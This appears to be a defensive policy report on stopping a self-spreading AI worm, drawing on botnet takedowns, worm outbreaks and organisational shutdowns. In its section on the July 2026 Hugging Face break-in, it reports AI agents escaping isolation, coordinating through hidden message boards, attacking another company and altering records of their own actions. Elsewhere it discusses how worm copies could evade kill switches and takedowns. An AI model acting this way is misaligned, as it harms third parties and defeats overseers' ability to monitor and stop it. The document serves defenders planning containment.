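Defenders can sometimes disable thousands of infected machines without touching them, by removing something the machines share, such as a domain name, a control server or a stolen account. This can be very quick and usually does little harm to anyone else. But the machines stay infected, and criminals who kept another way to reach them have often regained control within days or months. Copies of an AI worm that carries its own weights might share very little, although they would probably depend on a few machines or services early in an outbreak. An AI still running on its developer's servers is the easiest to stop, provided someone at the developer decides to stop it.

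### Domain names

WannaCry's kill switch was a domain name. When a copy arrived on a new machine, it tried to open a web page at a long, meaningless address that nobody had registered, and it shut down if the page loaded. The British researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed the address on 12 May 2017 and registered it for $10.69, intending to track the infection rather than stop it. From then on, most new copies shut down before they could encrypt files or spread.

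A copy that could not reach the address carried on. This happened on networks that sent web traffic through an intermediary server, because the worm could not use one. Administrators who blocked the address because it appeared in the malware also disabled the kill switch by mistake. Attackers tried to disable it for everyone by flooding the site with traffic. Somebody also has to keep such a domain running for years. In one week in December 2018, about 630,000 internet addresses were still contacting this one.

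An AI worm is unlikely to contain such a mistake. Its makers could add a kill switch, but Guan and colleagues warn that an agent with administrator control can disable any kill switch on its own machine. Their safeguards included a separate service, beyond their worm's reach, that prevented it from starting by accident outside the test network.

Conficker was much harder to stop through its domain names. Early versions generated 250 names a day and checked them for instructions. The creators had to register only one of these names, so defenders had to block them all. An alliance of security companies and internet registries, later called the Conficker Working Group, worked out the lists in advance and registered or blocked the names. The creators responded with a version that, from 1 April 2009, generated 50,000 names a day under more than 100 national and other domain endings. One name on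 an earlier list already belonged to Southwest Airlines, so blocking every name would have taken real websites offline.

Each infected machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names. If defenders missed one name on a given day, about 1% of the machines would find it. If they missed one every day for a month, about 26% would find at least one of the missed names. The group persuaded registries around the world to cooperate, but the new version could also pass updates directly from one infected machine to another. About a week later, the creators used those direct connections to install spam software and fake antivirus programs. An AI worm whose copies communicate directly could get round domain blocking in the same way.

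### Control servers and hosting companies

Police from eight countries took control of several hundred servers used by the Emotet botnet in January 2021. Infected machines contacted an outer layer of servers, which relayed the traffic to three main ones. Dutch police found two of these in the Netherlands. Investigators seized servers in both layers at about the same time, which left the operators little opportunity to move the botnet elsewhere.

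Emotet stayed down for almost ten months, until its operators used TrickBot to rebuild it. TrickBot had survived a takedown in October 2020, when Microsoft and its partners disabled 120 of the 128 servers they had identified. Removing 94% of a botnet's servers may achieve little if the rest can send infected machines the addresses of new ones.

Some botnets store the addresses of their next servers where nobody can delete them. In *Disrupting the Glupteba operation* (December 2021), Google said it expected the operators of this Windows botnet to try to regain control through data on the Bitcoin blockchain. By June 2022, they were running a new campaign. Because the blockchain is public, defenders who work out how the malware decodes the addresses can read them too, and then ask hosting companies to shut down each new server.

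On 11 November 2008, two internet providers disconnected McColo, a California hosting company that rented servers to the operators of several botnets. They acted after the journalist Brian Krebs presented evidence of abuse. Worldwide spam fell by roughly two thirds almost overnight, although the infected machines that sent it were still running. By the second half of March 2009, Google's mail filters were receiving as much spam as before the disconnection.

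The recovery began within days. McColo regained a connection for several hours on 15 November, and the operators of one botnet used the time to move their data to Russia. Another botnet, Srizbi, had a backup list of domain names, as Conficker did. The security company FireEye registered those names for about two weeks, then stopped because of the cost. Srizbi's operators registered the next ones and regained control of the infected machines. Governments or larger companies could easily have afforded the names, but nobody had arranged this in advance.

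### Software registries

A software registry is a public collection of ready-made code, called packages, that programmers build into their own products. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main registry for the JavaScript language. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm ran and stole the programmer's login tokens. If those tokens gave access to other packages, the worm published infected versions of those packages too.

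GitHub, which owns the npm package registry, removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked new uploads that contained signs of the worm. Because everyone downloaded from the same registry, GitHub could remove the infected versions for all users. It could not remove copies already on programmers' computers or recover the passwords and keys the worm had stolen.

GitHub also announced that it would phase out the long-lived tokens that made such attacks easy, and set 9 December as the date for revoking the older type. A new version of the worm appeared on 24 November. It infected roughly 800 packages and posted stolen data to more than 25,000 public code repositories. In late December, researchers found another version in a little-used package but saw no sign that it had spread widely.

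A takedown could also trigger the November version to destroy data. Researchers at GitLab found that if a copy lost access to both GitHub and npm, it would try to destroy the user's files. They warned that revoking all the stolen tokens or deleting the worm's repositories in bulk could trigger this on thousands of machines at once. Disconnecting a machine from the network might have the same effect. Before a large takedown, defenders should cut off a few test machines to see what the malware does. Reading an AI worm's code would not be enough to predict its response, because the model might generate that response only after losing contact.

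### Botnets of television boxes

Criminals have already built large botnets from the kind of cheap Android television boxes in Zhou and Freeman's scenario. Cleaning these boxes is particularly difficult because some are infected before anyone buys them. Claremont Graduate University (2025) lists three ways that a botnet called BADBOX 2.0 got its backdoor onto devices. A box could come with the backdoor, download it from a control server when first switched on, or receive it when the owner installed an app from an unofficial store. Taking down the control server stops new boxes from downloading the backdoor from it, but cannot remove the backdoor from boxes that came with it.

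In March 2025, the security company Human and its partners diverted traffic from more than 500,000 devices in the BADBOX 2.0 botnet to servers that defenders controlled. That July, Google sued the botnet's unidentified operators and put its size at more than ten million devices. The FBI and Google were still looking for the operators in January 2026, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2026). By then, the criminals behind the Kimwolf botnet had shared a screenshot suggesting that they had broken into BADBOX 2.0's control panel. If defenders leave a control server running, a more aggressive group may take it over.

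Kimwolf spread through residential proxy services, which rent out home internet connections so that a customer's traffic appears to come from an ordinary household. A flaw in many of these services let Kimwolf's operators reach other devices on the same home network. According to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026), dozens of providers fixed the flaw after the security company Synthient described it in January 2026. The fixes helped break Kimwolf into much smaller pieces, and network operators could handle their attacks far more easily. Defenders achieved this by repairing shared services rather than removing them, without first cleaning millions of boxes.

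Attacks on Kimwolf's control servers had a less lasting effect at first. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the developers had added a function in response to takedowns in December 2025. In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against the infrastructure behind Kimwolf and three other botnets. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old suspected of running Kimwolf (Krebs on Security, 2026). It is hard to say how much the repairs, seizures and arrest each contributed because they came so close together.

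Authorities and technology companies also acted against the proxy services. iTnews' *Google busts giant IPIDEA residential proxy network* reported that Google's action against IPIDEA reduced the number of devices available to criminals by millions. In July 2026, the FBI seized hundreds of domains belonging to NetNut, which security companies had linked to Popa, a botnet of at least two million devices, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

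The latest large operation, in late October 2026, targeted XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million television boxes. Ben Brundage, Synthient's founder, told Krebs on Security that this count was "highly conservative". Google concluded that a Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong, had put a backdoor in the boxes and sold access to criminals. Google took legal action to remove the control servers and domains, and stopped certifying the company's devices. Google expected the operation to cut the botnet's access to at least ten million other devices. However, the groups that had bought access from Videostrong also had other ways to distribute their software.

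A takedown was the only realistic measure against XCPE. If an owner deleted the backdoor, the TV box reinstalled it from protected storage at the next restart, according to IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026). The takedown stopped the backdoor from receiving instructions but left it on the boxes. Google and its partners must therefore keep control of the old domains, or another criminal could register one and send the boxes new instructions.

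XCPE's operators could silently install programs on any machine they controlled. A criminal with that access could have put an AI worm on 1.3 million machines almost at once. A worm that started on one machine and doubled every three days would take about two months to reach that many. Ordinary botnets are therefore worth dismantling before an AI worm appears. Once such a worm was installed and could run by itself, taking down the original botnet's servers would probably do little to stop it.

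### What an AI network might share

Even a worm that could run by itself might use outside services, because these offer better models and faster computers.

If the copies used stolen accounts with an AI company and the company closed those accounts, the worm would need more stolen accounts or a model of its own. A business can also cut off AI agents inside its own systems. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from the software company MuleSoft that can block the credentials of one agent or of a whole company account. It works on agents that need those credentials, but a worm that entered through another flaw might not need them.

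Rented cloud machines would be a more useful target because they are powerful enough to run large models. Before switching them off, the cloud company should copy their disks and memory if it can do so quickly, because the copies may show which other machines used the model. The main danger is that the worm could move to another provider while the first is investigating. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described control systems that moved themselves between public services. Cloud companies would have to share details of suspicious accounts within hours and close them at roughly the same time.

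The copies might also exchange messages through an ordinary online service. In February 2026, Google and its partners disrupted an espionage campaign that used Google Sheets, an online spreadsheet, to send commands to hacked computers. According to TechRadar's *Google takes down telecom hackers using Sheets and SaaS apps*, the spies had reached 53 organisations in 42 countries. To stop such messages, a network owner would have to block Google Sheets for all its users, while Google could disable the spies' accounts without affecting anyone else's.

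Removing a model's weights from public sites would not remove them from the internet. In March 2023, somebody leaked the weights of Meta's first Llama model, which the company had shared only with approved researchers. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but people kept passing them around on file-sharing networks. A worm's makers could distribute weights the same way, and popular open-weight models already have many more copies in circulation. Removal makes most sense in the first hours, to slow new infections. The site should be ready to restore the file for legitimate users once the worm has found another source.

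New copies may also need ordinary software. The worm built by Guan and colleagues installed supporting packages on each machine from a local store that the researchers had set up to imitate the internet. A company could let its servers download packages only from an approved internal store. This would inconvenience programmers but be much less disruptive than disconnecting the company. It would not stop a worm that carried its own packages.

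### Does an AI worm really have no single point of control?

Guan and colleagues say there is "no single point of control whose removal halts propagation" of their worm. This reasonably describes how they designed it to work after it has captured several powerful machines, but they did not test this in the main experiment.

In the 15 main runs, only the first attacking machine could contact the shared pool of processors that ran the model. Each new copy sent its requests to the copy that had created it, which passed them up the chain to the first machine. The answers came back the same way. Switching off the first machine would have left all the copies without a model. A fifth-generation copy also depended on the four machines between it and the first, so cleaning any of those would have cut it off unless it could find another route.

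A worm in a real outbreak would not need this arrangement, because its copies could switch between captured machines running the model. But the main runs could not show how well this switching works once defenders start removing machines.

The separate test on machines with graphics processors fills part of the gap. The researchers gave the worm administrator passwords for five such machines, so it did not have to break in, and it set up the model in 69% of attempts. When success required only a working copy that used the existing pool, the rate was 94%. So when the worm failed to set up the model, it usually still spread to the machine but depended on the pool for a model.

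If a worm captured all five machines and tried once on each to set up an independent source of reasoning, a 69% success rate would give it three or four. Defenders could still find and isolate so few machines, but removing only one would not be enough. The number of control points therefore grows with the outbreak. Shutting down an outside server may stop every copy at once while the worm still depends on that server alone, but a week later it might only slow them down.

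### When the developer owns the machines

A developer can stop a model that has not left the developer's servers, but may not do so in time, as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when agents it meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that used an improvised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face.

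The technical report from OpenAI and its other publications give the following sequence.

| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected unusual scanning inside OpenAI's research network | Staff traced it to the test, but on-call responders advised that they did not need to stop the run |
| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by the agents crashed a shared software server | OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
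| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumed its tests, and agents created a new message board | OpenAI's security team did not notice the new board |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials |
| 19–20 July | An alert flagged suspicious activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the test runs, connected them to the break-in and informed Hugging Face |

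OpenAI's action on 5 July was similar to a botnet takedown. The company removed the agents' shared server, which also erased their message board, but then started running agents again on the same model. Within about a day, the agents found another way to exchange messages through the replacement server. OpenAI notes that the model was being trained while the earlier message board existed. Replacing the server could not remove anything the model had learned from using that board.

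The attack on Hugging Face died down before OpenAI discovered it. Wijk and colleagues found that activity fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators the researchers had identified. The agents had also failed to find what they were looking for. The drop in activity is fairly good evidence that stopping the runs earlier would have stopped the attack. Hugging Face would still have needed to clean its machines and replace stolen credentials, because ending the runs does not undo what the agents did on other people's systems.

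After discovering the break-in, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the main model involved. It also paused its most advanced models in the research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. Teams restarted each type of work after deciding it was safe. The company later paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August. The company said the response caused significant cost and delay to its research, although the incident itself did not affect the availability of its products.

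OpenAI aims to issue a severe alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting the activity. Under its new rule, staff must then pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, so a pause could take about an hour. On 8 July, more than 50 agents found the message board within a few hours and exchanged over a thousand messages. An hour would have been quick enough to stop them long before they reached Hugging Face, but it may be too slow for future agents.

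The rule addresses the mistake of 27 June, when staff saw a warning and let the test continue, but it depends on the system detecting the problem. OpenAI's monitoring of the models' written reasoning did not cover the tests in which the incident occurred. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that closely watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring" (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

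OpenAI's claim that its current system would have given more than a day's warning deserves some caution. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it used the investigation to improve its detection of similar behaviour. A system may detect an incident its developers have studied but miss a different one. The agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts they checked, though the agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. A monitoring system should therefore compare the agents' records with network logs that the agents cannot change.

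According to Axios, METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person. That seems sensible for internal tests, where a false alarm would delay some research. It would be riskier for a model that hospitals or emergency services use, so a developer should be able to stop one group of agents without stopping every customer's service. Developers also need to decide who may restart the agents. OpenAI's tests resumed two days after the first shutdown, before the people in charge understood what the agents had been doing. A pending bill in the US House of Representatives, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let federal officials order companies to disable models that could cause catastrophic harm. Such an order could help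 if a company refused to act, but it would probably come too late to replace the company's own emergency shutdown.

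## Shutting down an organisation's own network

An organisation can stop a worm from spreading inside its network by disconnecting the whole network. It doesn't need to find any copies of the worm first, or to get a court order or outside help. But the healthy machines lose their connections too, and restoring them takes far longer than cutting them off. Colonial Pipeline, Ireland's health service and Jaguar Land Rover all shut themselves down after break-ins, and took between about five days and more than four months to restore normal service. An organisation that has divided its network in advance may be able to disconnect only part of it.

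### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet, which at the time connected about 60,000 computers. It entered Unix machines through flaws in two common programs and by guessing passwords. The worm's check for copies already on a machine often failed, so extra copies slowed infected machines down and people soon noticed.

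Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, described the response at MIT, where they worked. They judged complete disconnection inconvenient but very effective at stopping the worm. Many sites turned off only their email, because they had heard that the worm used a mail program. This didn't stop the worm, which had other ways in, but it delayed the emails in which programmers explained how to block it. Early on 3 November, Andy Sudduth of Harvard anonymously posted a warning with three steps that would prevent further infections. According to its time stamps, the message reached one of MIT's main computing projects about 50 hours later, probably because a mail relay on its route was offline for most of the crisis.

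Sites that disconnected completely were safe from new infections, but they couldn't receive fixes or report what they had discovered. Eric Allman, who wrote the mail program, recalled in Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20* that recovery took longer because disconnecting had broken the main communications channel. MIT and the University of California, Berkeley, never cut their outside connections, and their programmers worked together to analyse the worm.

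MIT could stay online partly because its departments could disconnect separately. The Media Lab cut itself off for 27 hours and the mathematics department for five. At the Laboratory for Computer Science, a student first turned off shared network equipment. When people with other kinds of computers complained, that student and another turned it back on and unplugged only the Unix machines.

A modern organisation can avoid the communications problem cheaply by keeping a few laptops that have never joined its network and can get online through a mobile connection. These would be especially useful against an AI worm, because defenders would need continuing reports of new ways it was breaking in rather than one set of fixes.

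### Precaution in the English health service

WannaCry reached England's National Health Service on 12 May 2017. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and some other services. The worm infected 34 trusts and locked their staff out of devices. The other 46 reported disruption but no infection, although some of them had a few infected devices.

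Some of the 46 trusts had shut down email and other systems on their own initiative because no central advice had arrived. Others had disconnected from the network that linked NHS sites, or couldn't get records and test results from an infected trust that had shut down its systems. The National Audit Office doesn't say how many trusts each cause affected.

NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated a total of about 19,494 with uncounted repeat appointments included. At least 139 patients had an urgent referral for possible cancer cancelled. Neither appointment total includes GP appointments, and the National Audit Office doesn't divide them between infected and uninfected trusts. Its report still gives the clearest available count of the disruption that precautions can cause, but it counts affected trusts rather than patients.

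Trusts that had installed Microsoft's patch on all their machines gained nothing by shutting down, since WannaCry could not have infected them. The kill switch also stopped the worm from locking more devices that evening. With an AI worm, a hospital could not confirm it was safe by checking for one patch, so many more uninfected organisations would have a good reason to disconnect. Precautionary shutdowns could then do much more harm in total than they did in 2017.

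### Colonial Pipeline, Ireland and Jaguar Land Rover

In the next three cases, people broke into the networks and directed the attacks themselves.

Colonial Pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on one of its business computers. Joseph Blount, then the chief executive, told a Senate committee that a control-room supervisor ordered a shutdown and staff stopped all 5,500 miles of pipeline in about 15 minutes. They wanted to keep the attackers away from the systems that control the pipeline. Colonial restarted it on 12 May, after panic buying had emptied many petrol stations. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, some of which the Justice Department recovered, and Blount expected repairing its systems to cost tens of millions more. In 2022, the US pipeline regulator proposed penalties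 of almost $1 million. It alleged that Colonial had not planned adequately for a manual shutdown and restart, and that this had contributed to the national disruption.

At about 1 a.m. on 14 May 2021, attackers began encrypting computers at the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health service. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review commissioned by the HSE, gives a detailed timeline. Hospitals started reporting problems at 2:50. On a call at 5:10, network specialists decided to cut every connection within the national health network and between it and the internet. By 10:00, the HSE was switching off all its systems. The Stack reported that 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled services.

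A month later, the HSE had restored only about half of its applications, and restoring 99% of them took 130 days. The attackers released a decryption tool within a week, even though the HSE had refused to pay them. Without it, recovery would probably have taken considerably longer. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) put the HSE's costs for 2021 at €51 million. This excludes much of the staff time and all costs at the "voluntary" hospitals, which independent organisations run within the public system.

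Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), a British carmaker, shut down its own systems to limit a cyberattack in 2025, according to The Record's *Cyberattack forces Jaguar Land Rover to tell staff to stay at home*. The company halted production for about five weeks from 1 September, and JLR (2026) reported that output returned to normal only in mid-November. The fullest public estimate of the cost, from the non-profit Cyber Monitoring Centre, is £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, with £1.9 billion most likely, according to Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'*. More than 5,000 other organisations were also affected, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*, and the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to support the carmaker's suppliers.

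A shutdown in response to a worm would cause the same loss of service. Disconnecting from the internet cut off the HSE's attackers. But an AI worm that had captured a suitable graphics processor inside the network would not need an outside connection, so the organisation would have to cut internal links as well. A worm that only spread would leave data readable, which could make recovery faster than it was in Ireland. PwC thought the Irish attack could have been much worse if the ransomware had been able to spread by itself to medical devices.

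### How much of the cost came from the shutdown

Most of the fuel shortage probably came from Colonial's decision to stop deliveries, because its investigators found no evidence that the attackers had reached the pipeline controls. But CNN reported at the time that the attack had disabled the billing system. If Colonial would have stopped deliveries for that reason anyway, the attack caused part of the shortage.

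The Irish auditor offers a rare direct comparison between disruption from the shutdown and disruption from the attack itself. Some voluntary hospitals' own systems still worked, and their main problems arose because the HSE had withdrawn the national systems they relied on. At the worst-hit hospitals, the attackers had encrypted local systems or damaged a central system the hospital depended on. Nobody has estimated the difference in cost. The Stack says the ransomware affected more than 80% of the HSE's computer systems, so most of the long outage would probably have happened even without the shutdown.

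The sources separate the costs least clearly for Jaguar Land Rover. JLR (2025) attributed a 24% fall in quarterly revenue to production stoppages that it had "initiated" and to the planned withdrawal of older Jaguar models. Revenue in the next quarter was down 39%, again partly for reasons other than the attack. The company also reported £196 million of cyber-related costs, but DIGIT notes that this figure excluded lost sales and that the company gave no detailed breakdown.

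Analysts estimated losses of about £50 million a week during the shutdown, or £250 million over five weeks. City AM's *£1.9bn price tag makes JLR Britain’s most expensive cyber attack* reported that the carmaker would bear more than half of the £1.9 billion loss, or more than £950 million. The larger figure includes recovery costs and lower sales, so much of the damage may have come after the five weeks or from the attack itself. The Cyber Monitoring Centre counts business interruption, incident response, computer rebuilding and supply chain losses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. Even a full breakdown into these categories would not show how much the shutdown added to the losses, because the attackers might have stopped production if the company had stayed connected.

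### What to cut first

An organisation should disconnect its backups first, because it can do so in minutes without interrupting anybody's work, and may be unable to recover if it loses them. Maersk nearly lost every copy of its login records.

The organisation should next cut its connection to the internet, along with any private links to suppliers and partners. It should then isolate the servers that manage logins and the machines with large graphics processors, where the worm may be running its model, before cutting the links between departments or sites. If it doesn't know which parts are infected, it should cut all of these links and reopen them as it learns more.

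Disconnecting the offices leaves some of the organisation's machines online. An infected laptop at an employee's home can still attack other machines through the home internet connection. Rented cloud servers also keep running, and somebody has to isolate them through the cloud company's controls. An administrator who can reach those controls only from the office network should arrange another way in before disconnecting the office.

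### Disconnecting or powering off

Disconnecting an infected machine but leaving it on is usually better than switching it off, because its memory may hold stolen passwords, the addresses of other copies of the worm, and the worm's latest instructions to itself. The Morris worm deleted its own program file while it ran. Students at MIT worked out what it did from the program and a record of its memory, which they obtained from a machine where it was still running.

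Restarting a machine also clears its memory, and it may not remove the infection. The day before the Irish ransomware ran, a security company warned the HSE of threats that its antivirus software had not dealt with on at least 16 systems. According to PwC, the HSE's security team asked colleagues to restart servers. By then, the attackers had set up their malware on the first infected PC so that it would survive a restart.

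The advantage of powering off a machine is that it stops whatever the worm is doing there. A disconnected copy could still delete files, and some malware does so when it loses contact. Whether to power off or disconnect depends on the machine.

| Machine | First action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Infected server or PC | Disconnect it and leave it on | Investigators can copy its memory |
| Machine that is destroying or encrypting files | Cut the power | The files are usually worth more than the evidence |
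| Virtual machine, which runs as software on a larger computer | Disconnect it, then suspend it with memory saved | This stops the worm and keeps the evidence |
| Healthy machine in an isolated group | Leave it on | Staff may still be able to use it for local work |
| Medical scanner or factory controller | Disconnect it if it can work alone; otherwise follow its safe shutdown procedure | A sudden loss of power or data could injure somebody |

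### Who gives the order

Colonial's supervisor could stop the pipeline without waiting for the chief executive. In Ireland, specialists decided to disconnect about 50 minutes before the chief executive notified the board. Both decisions were fast because people close to the problem had, or believed they had, the authority to act.

The English health service had a plan for cyberattacks but had never tested it locally. When WannaCry hit, it wasn't clear at first who was in charge, and trusts reported the attack to several organisations, including the police. NHS England's emergency team first heard of the attack at 1:06 p.m., but it wasn't decided until 6:45 p.m. that NHS England would lead the response, and by then many trusts had made their own decisions.

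How much authority the person on duty needs depends on what the worm does. Ransomware can encrypt a server while managers are still joining a call. But if an AI worm only spreads, and infections double every three days, an hour's delay adds about 1% to the number of infected machines, and a day's delay adds 26%. The organisation can therefore spend an hour checking that the alarm is real and asking which services a shutdown would disrupt.

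A sensible rule would let the engineer on duty cut the internet connection or isolate one department immediately, since both steps are easy to reverse. A complete shutdown would need approval from a named executive, or a deputy on nights and holidays, and from somebody who understands the danger of a shutdown to patients or the public. If neither the executive nor the deputy answered within, say, 30 minutes, the engineer could go ahead. The organisation should write this down so that the engineer doesn't have to weigh the outbreak against the risk of being fired.

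### Working by hand and staying in touch

Each department should know in advance which services it can run without a network, and for how long. Irish hospitals could still take X-rays, for example, but doctors couldn't view older images or share new ones across the national network. Radiotherapy stopped at five centres, and the HSE arranged urgent care in private hospitals. Colonial briefly ran one section of its pipeline by hand, using fuel that was already available.

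PwC found that the parts of the Irish health service that still relied on paper records were arguably the best prepared. But working on paper was slower for everyone, and paper forms don't prompt staff for missing information as a computer does. Once the computers were back, staff had to enter the paper records into them, and the HSE reported that some data could not be recovered. Within days of the shutdown, managers recognised that the people working on recovery were at risk of burnout and introduced rotas.

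The HSE had no ready list of the clinical systems to restore first, so its teams could not start with the most important ones. A company's list may include routine systems such as invoicing and parts distribution. On 25 September, the carmaker JLR announced in its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) that it had expanded its capacity to process invoices so that it could pay suppliers, and that it was returning its main parts warehouse to full operation. Both steps helped other businesses keep operating while JLR's own factories were still closed.

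The HSE lost its email and its networked phones at once. Staff used mobile phones, older analogue lines, fax machines and face-to-face meetings. Senior managers had clean mailboxes the next day, but the first clean laptops took five days to arrive. Staff got permission to use personal email for crisis messages that same day. During WannaCry, NHS staff shared information unofficially through WhatsApp on their own phones, and trusts and national bodies told the National Audit Office that this worked well.

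Organisations can prepare for this with a printed list of mobile numbers, a messaging group outside their own systems and a fixed time for conference calls. They also need a way to check who is calling. In 1988, the MIT team phoned a colleague at Berkeley, but someone else answered, and the team had trouble persuading that person that they were not the attackers. AI can now imitate a colleague's voice, so staff should call back on a number from the printed list before following an instruction to reconnect a network or install a patch.

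### Dividing the network in advance

An organisation segments its network by putting machines into groups and placing a firewall, a device that filters traffic, between them. The firewall blocks everything except the connections each group needs. A hospital might let its scanners send images to one storage server but not communicate with office PCs. If a worm appeared among the PCs, the hospital could close the scanners' connection to the server and keep scanning patients.

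Ireland's national health network had few such barriers. PwC described it as "flat", a design that made it equally easy for staff to reach the applications they needed and for attackers to move between organisations. The specialists who met at 5:10 a.m. had no existing boundary between infected and healthy parts of the network, so disconnecting everything was reasonable.

Barriers between machines don't help much if the same password works on both sides. The HSE's login system and those of some hospitals trusted each other, so a user logged in to one could use services in the other. The Comptroller and Auditor General found that this helped the attackers to reach Beaumont Hospital in Dublin and the Department of Health. Both noticed suspicious activity and prevented widespread encryption, so good monitoring partly made up for the weak boundary. Each segment should have its own administrator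 accounts, especially if the attacker is an AI worm whose copies share stolen passwords.

The benefit also depends on acting before the worm spreads across segments. Suppose a company has 1,000 machines in 20 equal segments. If a worm infects 20 machines in one segment, the company can contain it by disconnecting that segment's 50 machines. If the 20 infections are scattered at random, they will affect about 13 segments, and the company will have to disconnect almost two thirds of its network. Segmentation therefore has to slow the worm's movement between segments as well as allow the company to disconnect them separately. The experiment by Guan and colleagues can't show how much segmentation would slow an AI worm, because their network had no internal barriers.

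Introducing segmentation during an outbreak is very hard. Staff first have to find out which machines exist and which connections each one needs. The HSE was still compiling its list of equipment after the attack. Staff then have to install firewalls, write the rules and find out what these changes have broken. They would have to keep the network disconnected while they did all this, or the worm could keep spreading.

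Each segment must also be able to work alone. In 1988, the MIT team wanted to watch the Morris worm on a few isolated computers, but decided against complete isolation because all their Unix workstations relied on shared servers to find other machines and store files. Staff in a modern hospital department may similarly be unable to log in without a server in another building. The simplest test is to disconnect one segment for an hour on a quiet night, with staff standing by, and record what stops working.

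## Filtering or shutting down the internet

Internet providers can protect millions of customers at once by blocking the traffic a worm uses. This worked well against Slammer in 2003 because almost nobody needed that kind of traffic for anything else. An AI worm could use ordinary encrypted web connections, which providers can't block without cutting off the web. Governments can disconnect a whole country, as Iran did for 88 days in 2026, but nobody has a workable way to shut down the internet worldwide. Even after a complete shutdown, every infected machine would still need to be cleaned.

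### How providers blocked Slammer

Slammer sent every packet to port 1434, a number that indicated the packet was for Microsoft's database software. The whole worm fitted into one 404-byte packet. Providers could block it by adding one rule to equipment they already owned. Hardly any important traffic used the port, so almost everything the rule stopped was the worm. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) described this as the ideal situation for filtering. They warned that if the worm had used the port for web pages, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm.

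The filters came too late to limit the infection, but they helped to restore service. John Kristoff, then a network operator at DePaul University in Chicago, recalled in APNIC's *Slammer* (2023) that a handful of infected machines had filled the university's entire internet connection. Security specialists identified the traffic almost immediately and recommended blocking the port it used. Many of the large networks that carry traffic for smaller ones were reluctant, because they saw their job as delivering packets, not providing a firewall. Some had spare capacity and kept forwarding the worm to networks that had none. Many large networks eventually added temporary filters, some of which were still in place 20 years later, when Kristoff could no longer find a single copy of Slammer.

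Kristoff chose a milder measure for DePaul, capping the type of traffic Slammer used at a tenth of each local connection's capacity. Ordinary programs almost never reached that limit. A similar cap on uploads from homes would barely slow an AI worm. Sending a 4-gigabyte model at one megabit a second takes about nine hours, and that delay would lengthen a three-day doubling time by only about six hours.

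### How quickly providers must act, and how many must take part

*Internet Quarantine*, by Moore and colleagues, simulated two ways of blocking a worm like Code Red among 360,000 vulnerable machines. Defenders could block all traffic from known infected addresses, or block any packet that contained the worm's code. In the most favourable version, where every network applied each block at the same moment, keeping the infection below 1% for 24 hours required blocking each infected address within 20 minutes or filtering by content within two hours.

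Filtering by content allows more time because one description of the code is enough to block every copy, while a list of addresses needs a new entry for each infected machine. The 20 minutes is also the average time an infected machine in the simulation took to infect another, so address blocking has the same deadline as cleaning, which is 4.3 days for a worm that doubles every three days. Address blocking was hopeless against the fastest worms of 2003, but providers might be able to do it quickly enough to stop a slow AI worm.

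The results were much worse when only some networks took part. Moore and colleagues assumed that content filters started after two hours and counted the infected machines after a day. When three quarters of networks filtered traffic at the edges of their customers' systems, the worm infected more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines. Filters in the 40 best-connected networks kept that share below 5%, because those networks also carry other networks' traffic. The ten best-connected networks lay on about 90% of the routes between vulnerable machines.

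When the simulated worm attacked ten times as many addresses a second, filters in the top 100 networks could not keep the infection below 18%, however quickly they started, because the worm spread along the few routes that avoided those networks.

These figures come from a map of the internet in 2001, when it had about 11,600 separately run networks. Large online companies have since built many private links and their own undersea cables, so the number of networks that would have to cooperate today is probably different.

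### Why an AI worm is harder to filter

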